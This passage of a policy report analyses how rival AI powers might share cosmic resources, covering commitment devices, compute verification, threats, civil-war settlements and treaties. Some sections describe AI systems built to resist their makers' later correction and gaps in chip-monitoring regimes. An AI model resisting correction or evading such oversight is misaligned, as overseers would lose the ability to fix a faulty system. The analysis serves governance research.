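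This arrangement works only if each side can see what the other is building and no single breach is decisive. Cold War arms treaties used satellites and inspections to monitor each side's weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both sides vulnerable so that one breach would not be decisive. Forethought suggests that two AI powers might each keep a way of disabling the other's systems. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength, which Fearon observes was common in European diplomacy. A leading AI power might likewise share chips or models whenever it pulled ahead.

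Forethought worries that one side could develop the decisive technology in secret. The cost of deterrence is another difficulty. Powell shows that a state may choose war if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat, and a balance of power over cosmic resources would have to last a very long time.

#### Renegotiation in stages

A series of short agreements limits how much either side can gain by breaking any one of them. It also lets governments postpone decisions about resources they don't yet understand, as the Antarctic Treaty did by allowing a review after 30 years. If power shifts only a little between one agreement and the next, Powell's condition for breakdown may never be met.

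Even if renegotiation prevents a war, the weaker side could still lose nearly everything. In the example where one state's chance of winning rises slowly to 95 percent, the two might renegotiate peacefully every year. By the end, the stronger state would insist on at least 76 of the 100 units, and the weaker one could insist on only 4.

#### AI systems that bind their makers

A government could give an AI system the authority to retaliate against a breach even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version of this for nuclear war, but Forethought expects AI to be able to match the retaliation to the size of the breach. A government could also install a system that would respond to the government's own breaches by doing enough damage at home to make cheating unattractive.

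A gentler version would be a superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers set out how their AI should behave.

The other side would have to confirm that the system worked as described, and that its owner had no second system without the restriction. A system that binds its makers also has to resist their later attempts to change it, so they might be unable to correct it if it turned out to be misaligned.

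#### A jointly built enforcer

The two powers could build a third force strong enough to defeat either of them, run by AI systems bound to uphold the deal. If humans ran such a force, it would be dangerous, because whoever captured it would control everyone. Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI could be much harder to capture, since both sides could check its motives and make it resistant to tampering.

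No one can do that reliably today. If the checks missed a flaw, both countries would have handed a decisive advantage to a misaligned AI, which the deal was supposed to help avoid. The enforcer would also have to be ready before either country could defeat it, and building it would take the kind of trust the two countries lacked.

#### Merging

Rivals could also combine parts of their governments or AI projects until neither could function well alone. Members of the European Union did this gradually with trade, competition policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought cites a 2025 proposal by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI together, which would leave no separate projects to race each other.

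A joint project works as a commitment only while each partner would lose a lot by leaving. A country that could copy the finished model, or seize the data centre where it ran, might suddenly be able to continue alone. Both partners would also need a say in what the project built, or they would just struggle for control within the project instead.

Forethought is fairly unsure whether any such deal could hold, but more hopeful than not, partly because governments could combine several of these methods. It also points out that a deal can be worth making even if it may fail. A government with logarithmic values and an even chance of winning should give up the race for a promised half if the chance that the deal leaves it with only 1 unit is below about 46 percent. A government with linear values and the same odds has no reason to accept any risk of betrayal.

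### What inspectors can check in 2026

Current work on verification is mostly about limits on AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would find existing AI chips, track new ones and check how they are used. Scher and colleagues think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They acknowledge that the political will is missing.

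Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined when such measures would stop working. They are fairly confident about chips in monitored buildings, because inspectors can use cameras, power measurements and repeated test runs, and can cut off the electricity as a last resort. New chips are also manageable for now, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

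Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Its catalogue of large data centres, which wasn't meant to be complete, gave locations for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. That gap will matter more if dangerous systems come to need less computing power.

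Better algorithms could bring that about, so a lasting halt might also have to restrict research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but says that some are not ready for use. Each side may also distrust the other's monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a way to record the data entering and leaving an AI cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to interpret these records to work out how the chips were used.

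These tools could help two powers keep the growth of their large data centres in balance. They are much less useful for proving what an AI system will do in a future crisis, and a self-binding system or a joint enforcer would require that proof. Finding a violation early helps only if someone can still respond to it.

### Enforcement between the stars

If two powers agreed to divide the galaxies, their descendants would have to keep the agreement across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a trade between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to make hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running hedonium might look just like one running copies of Earl, so Andy could break his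 promise and make hedonium on his side as well.

Even if Earl could detect the fraud, the news would take about two million years to reach him. Andy would benefit from Earl's honesty all that time, and Andy's other trading partners might take even longer to find out. In the balanced-growth example, anyone who valued the next period at least three-quarters as much as the present one had nothing to gain from cheating. If a period lasts two million years, meeting that threshold requires discounting the future by no more than about one part in seven million a year.

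Violence is also hard to punish. Neighbouring galaxies might learn of a conquest only millions of years later, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than send an expedition. If defence is easier than attack, that may keep peaceful galaxies quite safe, but it would also protect rulers who torture digital minds on a vast scale. Forethought also worries that settlers might waste resources in a race to claim territory, and that some technologies might destroy everything within reach. One speculative possibility is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and nobody could punish whoever triggered it.

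The proposed solution is to put an enforcer on every probe that leaves the solar system. This superintelligent "nightwatchman" is named after Robert Nozick's minimal state, which does little beyond protecting people and property. Forethought takes the idea from a passing suggestion in the scenario AI 2040.

The nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage within its colony and monitor new industry, computing and AI systems. It would block universe-destroying technology, astronomical suffering and attacks on other people's property. It would also stop any new probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman. Within those limits, settlers could govern themselves. Two distant parties could ask their local nightwatchmen to enforce a contract, so Earl would no longer have to wait two million years to learn whether Andy was cheating.

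For this to work, people have to agree on the rules before any unsupervised probe leaves, which might mean delaying settlement. They also need a way to update the rules as they discover new dangers, without letting anyone rewrite them for private advantage. The system has to be almost perfectly reliable, since there could be billions of colonies and a single failure might destroy them all. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code.

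Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same flaw. Different designs would reduce that risk, but each extra design would add another chance that one was faulty. A bad code could also block moral progress almost for ever, and many people would object to living under constant surveillance. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had separated the galaxies for good, but they would then stop preventing suffering.

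The plan would make moral trade between galaxies far more practical, but it would do little for a party that had already lost the race on Earth. If one country controlled the first probes, it could write the code to suit itself, and a nightwatchman would then enforce that country's terms as reliably as it would have enforced a fair division.

### How commitment makes threats credible

Anyone who can bind themselves to keep a promise can also bind themselves to carry out a threat. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post that surveys how AI systems might commit themselves, says this ability fundamentally changes both cooperation and conflict.

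In an example by Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice credibly commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she'll spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas he would have been glad to meet her if she had offered an ordinary moral trade.

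Threats work by moving the disagreement point. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units of value, and each would get 20 if they failed to agree. The surplus is 60, and Nash's rule splits it equally, so each gets 50. Now suppose Alice threatens to do something, if they fail to agree, that would leave her 5 units worse off and Bob 60 units worse off. The disagreement point becomes 15 for Alice and −40 for Bob. Under the same rule, Alice now gets 77.5 and Bob gets 22.5.

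The surplus has grown from 60 to 125, although Alice has created nothing of value. A large surplus can therefore mean that failure would be terrible, rather than that the parties have much to offer each other. If Bob made an equally bad threat in return, a deal would again give them 50 each, but a breakdown would now leave both at −45.

A threat is carried out only if it fails, and some would fail for the same reasons that bargaining fails before a war. Bob can't easily tell whether Alice has really committed to carrying out her threat, and she would claim to have done so even if she hadn't. Bob may also have committed, without Alice knowing, never to give in. If both commitments are real, the animals suffer and neither side gains anything.

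### How a few executed threats could cancel the gains

On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, for example because preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Even if the two count equally, a given amount of matter might be able to produce much more misery than bliss. Let w be the number of units of perfectly used resources needed to make up for the harm done by one unit spent on executed threats. If a fraction f of all resources goes to executed threats and the rest is used perfectly, the future is worth (1 − f) − wf, where 1 is the best possible outcome.

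| Harm per unit of resources, relative to good (w) | Share spent on threats that halves the value | Share that cancels it entirely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

A person who sets w at 100 would think a future where 1 percent of resources go to executed threats is no better than an empty universe.

Views that cap the value of good things and count bad things separately are also sensitive to threats. If the disvalue of bad things is capped at the same size, a large civilisation could easily reach both caps, and the total would then be zero at best. If it has no cap, the total could be far below zero. Forethought expects a mostly great future even if a few threats are carried out, but only on views that cap value, count good and bad things together, and don't weigh bad things much more than good ones. On linear views that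 don't weigh bad things more heavily, a few executed threats would do limited damage, but trade was least promising on those views.

Threats could also do harm even if no one carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

This complicates the case for sharing power. A single winner with a decisive advantage would have little reason to threaten anyone, because it could take what it wanted. Threats are a greater danger when several parties survive, want different things and can make binding commitments, which are also the conditions for large gains from trade. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might reasonably prefer a fairly harmless single winner to bargaining among many parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse think value-destroying threats could make some futures with trade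 worse than extinction.

### Protections against threats

MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. They haven't studied the problem in depth, and little public research exists, partly because publishing on threats might encourage people to make them.

The most obvious protection is a law against threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that all sides would accept one or that it would last, since parties who expected to profit from threats would have little reason to sign. A court would also have trouble telling threats from hard bargaining. Alice's offer to stop farming animals for a payment is an ordinary moral trade if she was going to farm them anyway, but extortion if she would farm them only to get the payment. The court would have to know what she would have done if Bob had never been willing to pay. Victoria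 and Paul faced the same problem of counterfactual trust.

The nightwatchman proposal avoids part of this difficulty by banning astronomical suffering whatever the motive. Alice couldn't carry out her worst threats in any supervised colony, so Bob could ignore them. She could still threaten smaller harms, or threaten to destroy things Bob valued in ways that caused no suffering. The ban would also come too late for threats made on Earth before the first probes left.

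Bob could instead commit to never giving in to threats. If Alice knew this before she committed, she would gain nothing by threatening him. But if she committed first, or didn't believe him, his refusal would lead to the harm he most wanted to avoid. Two parties who understood this might each rush to commit first, with little time to consider what they were binding themselves to.

Tobias Baumann proposed a subtler defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Bob would give the AI that bargains for him an extra goal, such as preventing anyone from making a particular kind of metal sphere, and make it care about this as much as it does about animal suffering. Alice could then get the same concessions by threatening to make spheres. If the talks failed, she would make harmless spheres and no animals would suffer.

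Surrogate goals would limit the damage from failed threats, but Bob would still lose resources to successful ones. Alice would also have to believe that Bob's AI really cared about spheres. If she suspected a trick, she would go back to threatening animals. And if the new goal made Bob's AI more willing to give in, the AI would attract more threats.

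## The historical record of dividing power and unclaimed resources

No country has ever gained a lead that its rivals could never reverse, so there is no direct historical test of a bargain over AGI. Perhaps the nearest case is the end of a civil war, when a rebel group gives up its army and agrees to live under a government that its enemy may control. The disarmed group may then be almost as helpless as the loser of an AGI race.

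### Civil wars and outside guarantees

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter, 1997) tries to explain the difference by examining 41 civil wars that ended in those years. The two sides held serious talks in 17 of them, and nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire. Only eight of the wars ended in a settlement that lasted five years.

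Walter attributes this to a commitment problem. Two states that make peace can each keep an army behind their own border, so neither gains much by cheating. The two sides in a civil war must disband or merge their armies. Even if they do this in small steps, at some point one side will be unable to defend itself, and the other can wait until then to break the agreement.

An outside power can protect both sides through this period. In six of the 41 wars, one promised to do so or sent troops, and all six ended in a lasting settlement. Only two of the other 35 did. A fairer comparison leaves out the 24 wars without serious talks, since there was no settlement to guarantee. That leaves six successes out of six with a guarantee and two out of eleven without one. The two that succeeded without a guarantee, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's explanation, because the warring parties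 there had no organised armies to disband.

These figures can't prove that the guarantees caused the peace. Outside powers may prefer to back settlements that already look likely to succeed.

In the talks over Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the rebel leader Robert Mugabe said he would rather control the army and let his white opponents hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. His side signed in 1979 only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops to stay until a new government was in place. Walter counts this settlement as a success because the war did not resume, but the white minority kept its guaranteed seats only while the law made them hard to remove. The new constitution reserved a fifth of the lower house for the minority and protected those seats for seven years, and Mugabe's government abolished them in 1987.

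Five years is a short test for a deal meant to be permanent. Sudan's 1972 settlement also counts as a success, although civil war returned in 1983. So does Lebanon's 1976 settlement, although historians usually date the country's civil war from 1975 to 1990.

Walter found that wars were no easier to settle when the stakes were easy to divide. Settlements ended two of the ten wars in which the sides lived in separate regions with similar resources, compared with four of the 23 in which a division looked impossible. Having a great deal to share may not help much if neither side trusts the other to respect the division.

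Fear of destruction also makes people more cautious than the models in earlier sections assume. Walter thinks that even a 95 percent safe disarmament plan would often be too risky for the groups involved. The government with logarithmic values could accept a 46 percent chance of betrayal, but it would still have one unit of resources if betrayed, while a betrayed rebel may be dead. Rivals for AGI might refuse a generous share of the galaxies unless they were first convinced that they would survive.

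The United States and China have no stronger country to guarantee a settlement between them, so the high success rate of guaranteed settlements is less encouraging than it looks.

### Which promises last

Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie are more optimistic about what enemies can arrange for themselves. In *Crafting Peace* (2007), they studied 108 civil wars that ended between 1945 and 1999.

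| How the war ended | Number of wars | Fighting resumed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military victory | 55 | 32 | 58% |
| Negotiated settlement | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Negotiated truce | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| Deal with, or imposed by, outsiders | 4 | 2 | 50% |

These rates are hard to compare because some countries had been at peace for much longer than others when the data ended. Greece had gone fifty years without another civil war, while Kosovo's settlement was seven months old. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2003) therefore uses survival analysis, which estimates how long something lasts even when some cases haven't ended yet. Across 38 wars settled between 1945 and 1998, peace was more likely to last when the settlement shared or divided more of four kinds of power: political, military, territorial and economic.

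One reason is that a group with protection in one area may still be exposed in another. Cabinet posts do little to protect a group from a coup if the other side controls the army. Another is that making concessions shows a party is serious, because it gives up something it wants. In the Philippines, the government gave the Moro National Liberation Front more autonomy on the island of Mindanao, and the Front gave up its demand for a separate state. Their 1996 agreement covered all four kinds of power. Angola's agreements covered few or none, and they soon collapsed.

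Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, recorded which power-sharing promises in peace agreements the parties carried out between 1989 and 2004. Peace was more likely to last if the parties merged their armed forces or gave a region more power to govern itself. Sharing posts in the central government made no clear difference. Jarstad and Nilsson think this is because the parties give up less by sharing posts, so doing so is weaker evidence of their intentions.

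In their data, the estimated risk of renewed fighting is practically zero once the parties have fully carried out a military or territorial promise, which probably means that no such peace failed. Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, had reached a similar conclusion about military promises from 16 agreements. But former enemies are also more likely to merge their armies when the peace is already going well, which may explain part of the link.

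If the pattern holds for AI, a trailing country should prefer controlling its own chips and weapons to holding seats on the board of a joint project.

What happens when a power-sharing arrangement expires also matters. *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* (Johnson, 2020) examines 168 pairs of governments and rebel groups that signed settlements between 1975 and 2015. Settlements were significantly more likely to end the conflict if they changed the constitution to guarantee the weaker side a lasting role, but not if they created a temporary coalition. In Johnson's list of 16 African settlements from 1990 to 2005, all eight with constitutional guarantees ended the fighting for at least five years, and none of the eight temporary arrangements did.

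A temporary coalition usually ends with an election, which the government is likely to win. Rebels who expect to lose therefore do best to return to war before they give up their weapons. In Angola in 1992, the settlement was on schedule when early results put the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, far behind, and he went back to fighting. A country losing the AGI race might abandon a deal for the same reason, even if the leading country had kept every promise so far.

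The African list probably makes constitutional guarantees look more effective than they are. One of the eight successes is Angola's final agreement in 2002, but government troops had killed Savimbi weeks earlier, and his movement had little choice but to stop fighting.

### Settlements are not made at random

Comparisons like these can mislead in two directions. Mediators push hardest for agreements where violence is worst, so countries with agreements may look violent even if the agreements help. But enemies who are ready to compromise are more likely to sign, and they might have stopped fighting anyway.

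Mueller and Rauh (2023), in *Building Bridges to Peace*, addressed the first problem using data on more than 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020. They trained a program on past violence and about 5 million news articles to forecast each country's risk of conflict every month. They then compared how violence changed in the months around each agreement with how it changed in other countries during periods of similar risk.

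They found the largest effects for 73 comprehensive agreements, which tried to settle the main issues in a conflict. A year after such an agreement, the chance of any deadly political violence in a given month had fallen by 20 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the intensity of violence had fallen by 60 percent. Even so, almost 90 percent of all the agreements failed to stop the violence completely.

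The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In a 2022 draft, Mueller and Rauh simply compared violence before and after comprehensive agreements within the same countries, and found that it became about 10 percent less frequent and 30 percent less intense. They note that peacekeepers or foreign aid often arrive around the same time, so the estimates may include their effects. The estimates may also reflect leaders' willingness to compromise, which can differ between countries facing the same risk of violence. The study is good evidence that broad agreements reduce violence for a year or so, but it doesn't separate their effect from these other factors.

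New agreements replaced more than half of the 440 smaller ones within ten months, while nearly 90 percent of the comprehensive agreements were still in place at that point.

Mueller and Rauh also discuss research suggesting that power-sharing works when each group's formal share matches its real strength. On this view, the strongest group keeps its promises because the others could still rise up. This is discouraging for a bargain over AGI, because if one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, the other's real strength would fall to almost nothing, far below the half it had been promised.

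### Tordesillas: dividing lands nobody had seen

The parties to a civil war usually have a fair idea of what they are dividing, but Spain and Portugal did not when they signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. They drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, with newly found lands to the west going to Spain and those to the east to Portugal.

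The two kingdoms wanted different things, which made the deal easier to reach. Portugal mainly wanted to protect its sea route around Africa to Asia, and Spain wanted the islands Columbus had reached. Neither could measure longitude well enough to say exactly where the line ran, and a joint voyage they planned to settle the question never took place. Part of Brazil turned out to be on the Portuguese side.

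The treaty didn't set a boundary on the other side of the world, so when Spanish ships reached the Moluccas, the spice islands of present-day Indonesia, both kingdoms claimed them. In 1529 Spain sold its claim to Portugal for 350,000 ducats, and they agreed on a second line there. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which were on Portugal's side of the second line, while Portuguese settlers in Brazil moved far to the west of the first. The 1750 Treaty of Madrid replaced both lines with borders based mostly on the land each kingdom already held.

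The agreement formally lasted about 250 years, but the actual borders slowly moved to match the land each kingdom held. It survived partly because neither kingdom could take everything, and partly because they were willing to pay each other and renegotiate when they discovered something new.

Other countries had no reason to respect the division between Spain and Portugal. France and England sent their own expeditions, and the Dutch seized Portuguese posts in the Moluccas in 1605 and part of Brazil in 1630. The people who lived in these places had no say, and many of them lost their land, freedom or lives. A division of the cosmos between two governments could leave most of humanity in a similar position, with much less chance of challenging it later.

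### Antarctica: freezing the question

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica by the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed the Antarctic Treaty, which left every existing claim as it was. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim, and no country may make a new one. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear tests, and the countries with voting rights may inspect any station at any time.

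The treaty allowed a review after 30 years, which Forethought thinks may have made governments willing to sign it. When the 30 years were up in 1991, no government asked for a review. That year the members agreed to ban mining, after Australia and France had refused to support a 1988 convention that would have regulated it. From 2048, any voting member can ask for a conference to review the ban.

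Countries have tested the limits of the freeze. Argentina, for example, flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where she gave birth in 1978, apparently to support its claim. But no government has openly tried to take territory, and the freeze has lasted more than 60 years.

Twelve governments wrote the Antarctic Treaty, which set the original rules for the continent. Other countries could gain a vote only by doing substantial research there, which poor countries could seldom afford. In the 1980s Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against the treaty, which it saw as a private club, but it joined in 2011.

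The Antarctic Treaty is the most encouraging of the three treaties, but it was also the easiest to keep. Mining under kilometres of ice would have lost money, and no country could have used the continent to dominate the others. A freeze on claims to distant galaxies might hold for the same reasons until someone can reach them. Breaking it could then bring wealth or power, which has not so far been true of the Antarctic Treaty.

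### Outer space: agreeing on a word

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already covers the resources that a bargain over AGI would divide. It prohibits countries from appropriating the Moon, planets and other celestial bodies, and bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Only three countries had launched satellites when diplomats designed the treaty (Sandler 2025, *Governing Outer Space*). More than 110 countries have since joined, and none has claimed a celestial body. In 1976, eight equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory, but the countries with satellites there ignored the claims.

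The treaty doesn't define "appropriation", which mattered little until companies began to plan mining. A 2015 American law allows US citizens to own and sell whatever they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In 2020 NASA hired companies from several countries to collect lunar soil and sell it to the agency. The American and Luxembourg governments argue that owning the material is different from claiming the place it came from. Some other governments and legal scholars disagree, and some would allow mining only if the companies shared the proceeds.

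Attempts to settle the matter have failed. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have applied the ban on appropriation to extracted resources, but no spacefaring power ratified it. The United States has gathered 59 signatories for the Artemis Accords, which treat mining as legal. But the accords aren't binding, and China and Russia have not joined them. Sandler thinks the Outer Space Treaty's members are now too numerous and too divided to amend it, and proposes regular conferences to agree on what its terms mean.

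Countries could easily agree in the Outer Space Treaty that none of them owned the Moon, because none of them could use it yet. If a country with superintelligence started turning asteroids into computers, it could argue that it was only extracting resources rather than claiming territory. The treaty provides no court to rule on that argument and no force to stop the country.

### Arms control: a balance kept by inspection

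The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades limiting each other's nuclear weapons, although neither trusted the other. In 1972 they froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed almost no missile defences. Each side also promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance.

This sometimes worked well. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty for years, but admitted it in 1989 and took the radar down. One radar could not change the balance of power, so the United States could safely spend six years arguing about it. In a fast AGI race, a violation might decide the outcome within months.

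The same governments also signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. An AI project would be harder to hide than a biology laboratory, at least while it needs huge data centres.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice, as the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller states that might acquire missiles. Russia abandoned another arms treaty in response, but its survival was never in doubt because it still had far more missiles than the new defences could stop. A country that had fallen behind in AI might have no such protection if the leading country withdrew from a power-sharing agreement.

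New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty could be extended only once, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. China, whose arsenal is growing, was never part of it.

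Inspections therefore helped maintain a balance for about half a century, but the balance already existed because each country could destroy the other. Each treaty lasted only while both saw some benefit in it. This is fairly good evidence for the balanced growth that Forethought describes, provided neither side can secretly pull ahead, but it gives little reason to expect that one side would keep a promise to share after it had won.

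### Voucher privatisation: equal shares that did not stay equal

Even if a deal holds between governments, the people it is meant to benefit may lose their shares. Russia's voucher programme, which Forethought uses as a warning about hasty deals, began in 1992. The government issued about 148 million vouchers, one for nearly every citizen, with a face value of 10,000 roubles each. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that a voucher would be worth as much as two Volga cars. People could exchange their vouchers for company shares, put them in an investment fund or sell them for cash.

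Prices rose about 26-fold that year, which helps explain why so many people sold at once. Some people who chose a fund lost everything when it failed or turned out to be a fraud. Managers knew far more about their own companies, and the rules let them and their workers buy controlling stakes on favourable terms.

The vouchers explain only part of the concentration that followed. Many of the largest fortunes came from the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995, when the government borrowed from a few banks and put up its stakes in major oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the stakes cheaply, often to themselves. Citizens had never held those stakes, so a rule against selling vouchers would not have prevented these sales.

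An equal division of cosmic resources could go wrong if people sold their shares for far too little, or if officials kept the most valuable resources out of the division and later gave them to their allies. Good AI advisers might prevent the bad sales, and a limit on sales would protect people who ignored the advice, but neither would stop the officials.

### Promises by AI developers and governments

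In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise is unusual because OpenAI would give up the race without being offered anything in return.

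OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met this condition, and it was still competing in late 2026. The charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival's values were good enough and whether the rival was close enough to success, so OpenAI could keep the promise indefinitely without acting on it.

Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal risk. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the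 antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Even if the lawsuit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the detailed commitments that would make a slowdown believable.

Governments can make such agreements without breaking antitrust law, but so far they have agreed on little. When the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, they recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on it. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026, is somewhat more specific. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines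 or common limits on risk. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The two main contenders, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google or Meta.

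## Experiments and surveys: what people refuse to trade

The governments that signed these treaties were willing to bargain. But some people refuse to bargain over certain things, whatever they are offered, and others want something that no division of resources could give them.

### Preferences that can block a deal

Parties with linear values gain little from trade, but they can still split the galaxies. A split is much less useful to someone who wants a rule to hold everywhere. Suppose a government and its rival each hold half the galaxies, and the government believes nobody should ever copy a human mind. Extra galaxies won't satisfy the government while its rival goes on copying minds. But if the government needs only 1 percent of the galaxies for itself, it can offer the other 49 percent in return for a universal ban. A rival with linear values would then have 99 percent instead of 50,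 so it should accept if the ban reduces each galaxy's value to it by less than about half. If copying minds is the main thing the rival wants, no offer will be enough.

Rank is easy to trade when only one party cares about it. The other can concede first place in return for something else, and with a 51–49 split it gives up very little. If both want first place, no division will satisfy them both unless they care about different rankings. For example, one could have the largest population and the other the most advanced science.

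People may also want a rival to suffer, for example as punishment for a past war. Suppose a government counts each unit of value its rival gains as a loss of k units to itself. It will accept a deal only if it gains more than k times as much as its rival, which means taking more than k/(1 + k) of the surplus. That is a third if k is 0.5 and three-quarters if k is 3. If k is 1 or more for both governments, each demands more than half and they can't agree. Neither would even have a reason to avoid a disaster that hurt them equally. A less hostile rival could offer a spiteful government concessions to leave it alone, but this would reward threats.

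Some goods are hard to divide. For instance, two governments might both want Earth. They could draw lots, as Powell suggests, or one could take Earth and give the other extra galaxies. The second option works only if some number of galaxies would make up for losing Earth.

Very similar values can cause trouble too. Forethought uses the phrase "narcissism of small differences" for cases like Annie and Bob, who worship different gods. If each tolerates the other's worship, they can divide the galaxies, and one can buy a larger share from the other. But if each thinks that worshipping the wrong god is evil, both want a ban that holds everywhere, and a deal would require one of them to sell the right to practise their own religion.

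### Putting a price on sacred values

Most of these solutions involve compensating someone for giving up something they care about, and some people find the offer offensive. Psychologists call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied reactions to "taboo trade-offs", which exchange a sacred value for ordinary goods.

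In one experiment, 127 students from campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and houses, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and adoption rights. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Libertarians hardly minded either kind. More outraged students were also more likely to want to ban the purchases for everyone. Two governments that traded something sacred could therefore anger people who had no part in the deal, and those people might try to stop it.

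In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They were most outraged when he denied the boy the transplant, but they also objected to long deliberation. When he saved the boy, average outrage was 3.43 if he had thought about it for a long time and 1.51 if he had decided quickly. When he instead had one liver and two dying boys, people thought better of him for taking his time.

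A leader who spends months negotiating over something voters hold sacred could therefore lose support even if the talks end in a refusal. It might help to present a deal as a choice between two sacred things, such as national independence and the lives a misaligned AI would put at risk. Evidence from a real conflict gives some reason to doubt this would work.

### Peace deals with and without payment

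In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Each person read a hypothetical deal that would create two states but require a painful compromise from their own side. A random third of each group read only this deal, another third read it with a material benefit added, and the rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side added. The table shows three of the six sets of deals.

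| Who read it | Their side's compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
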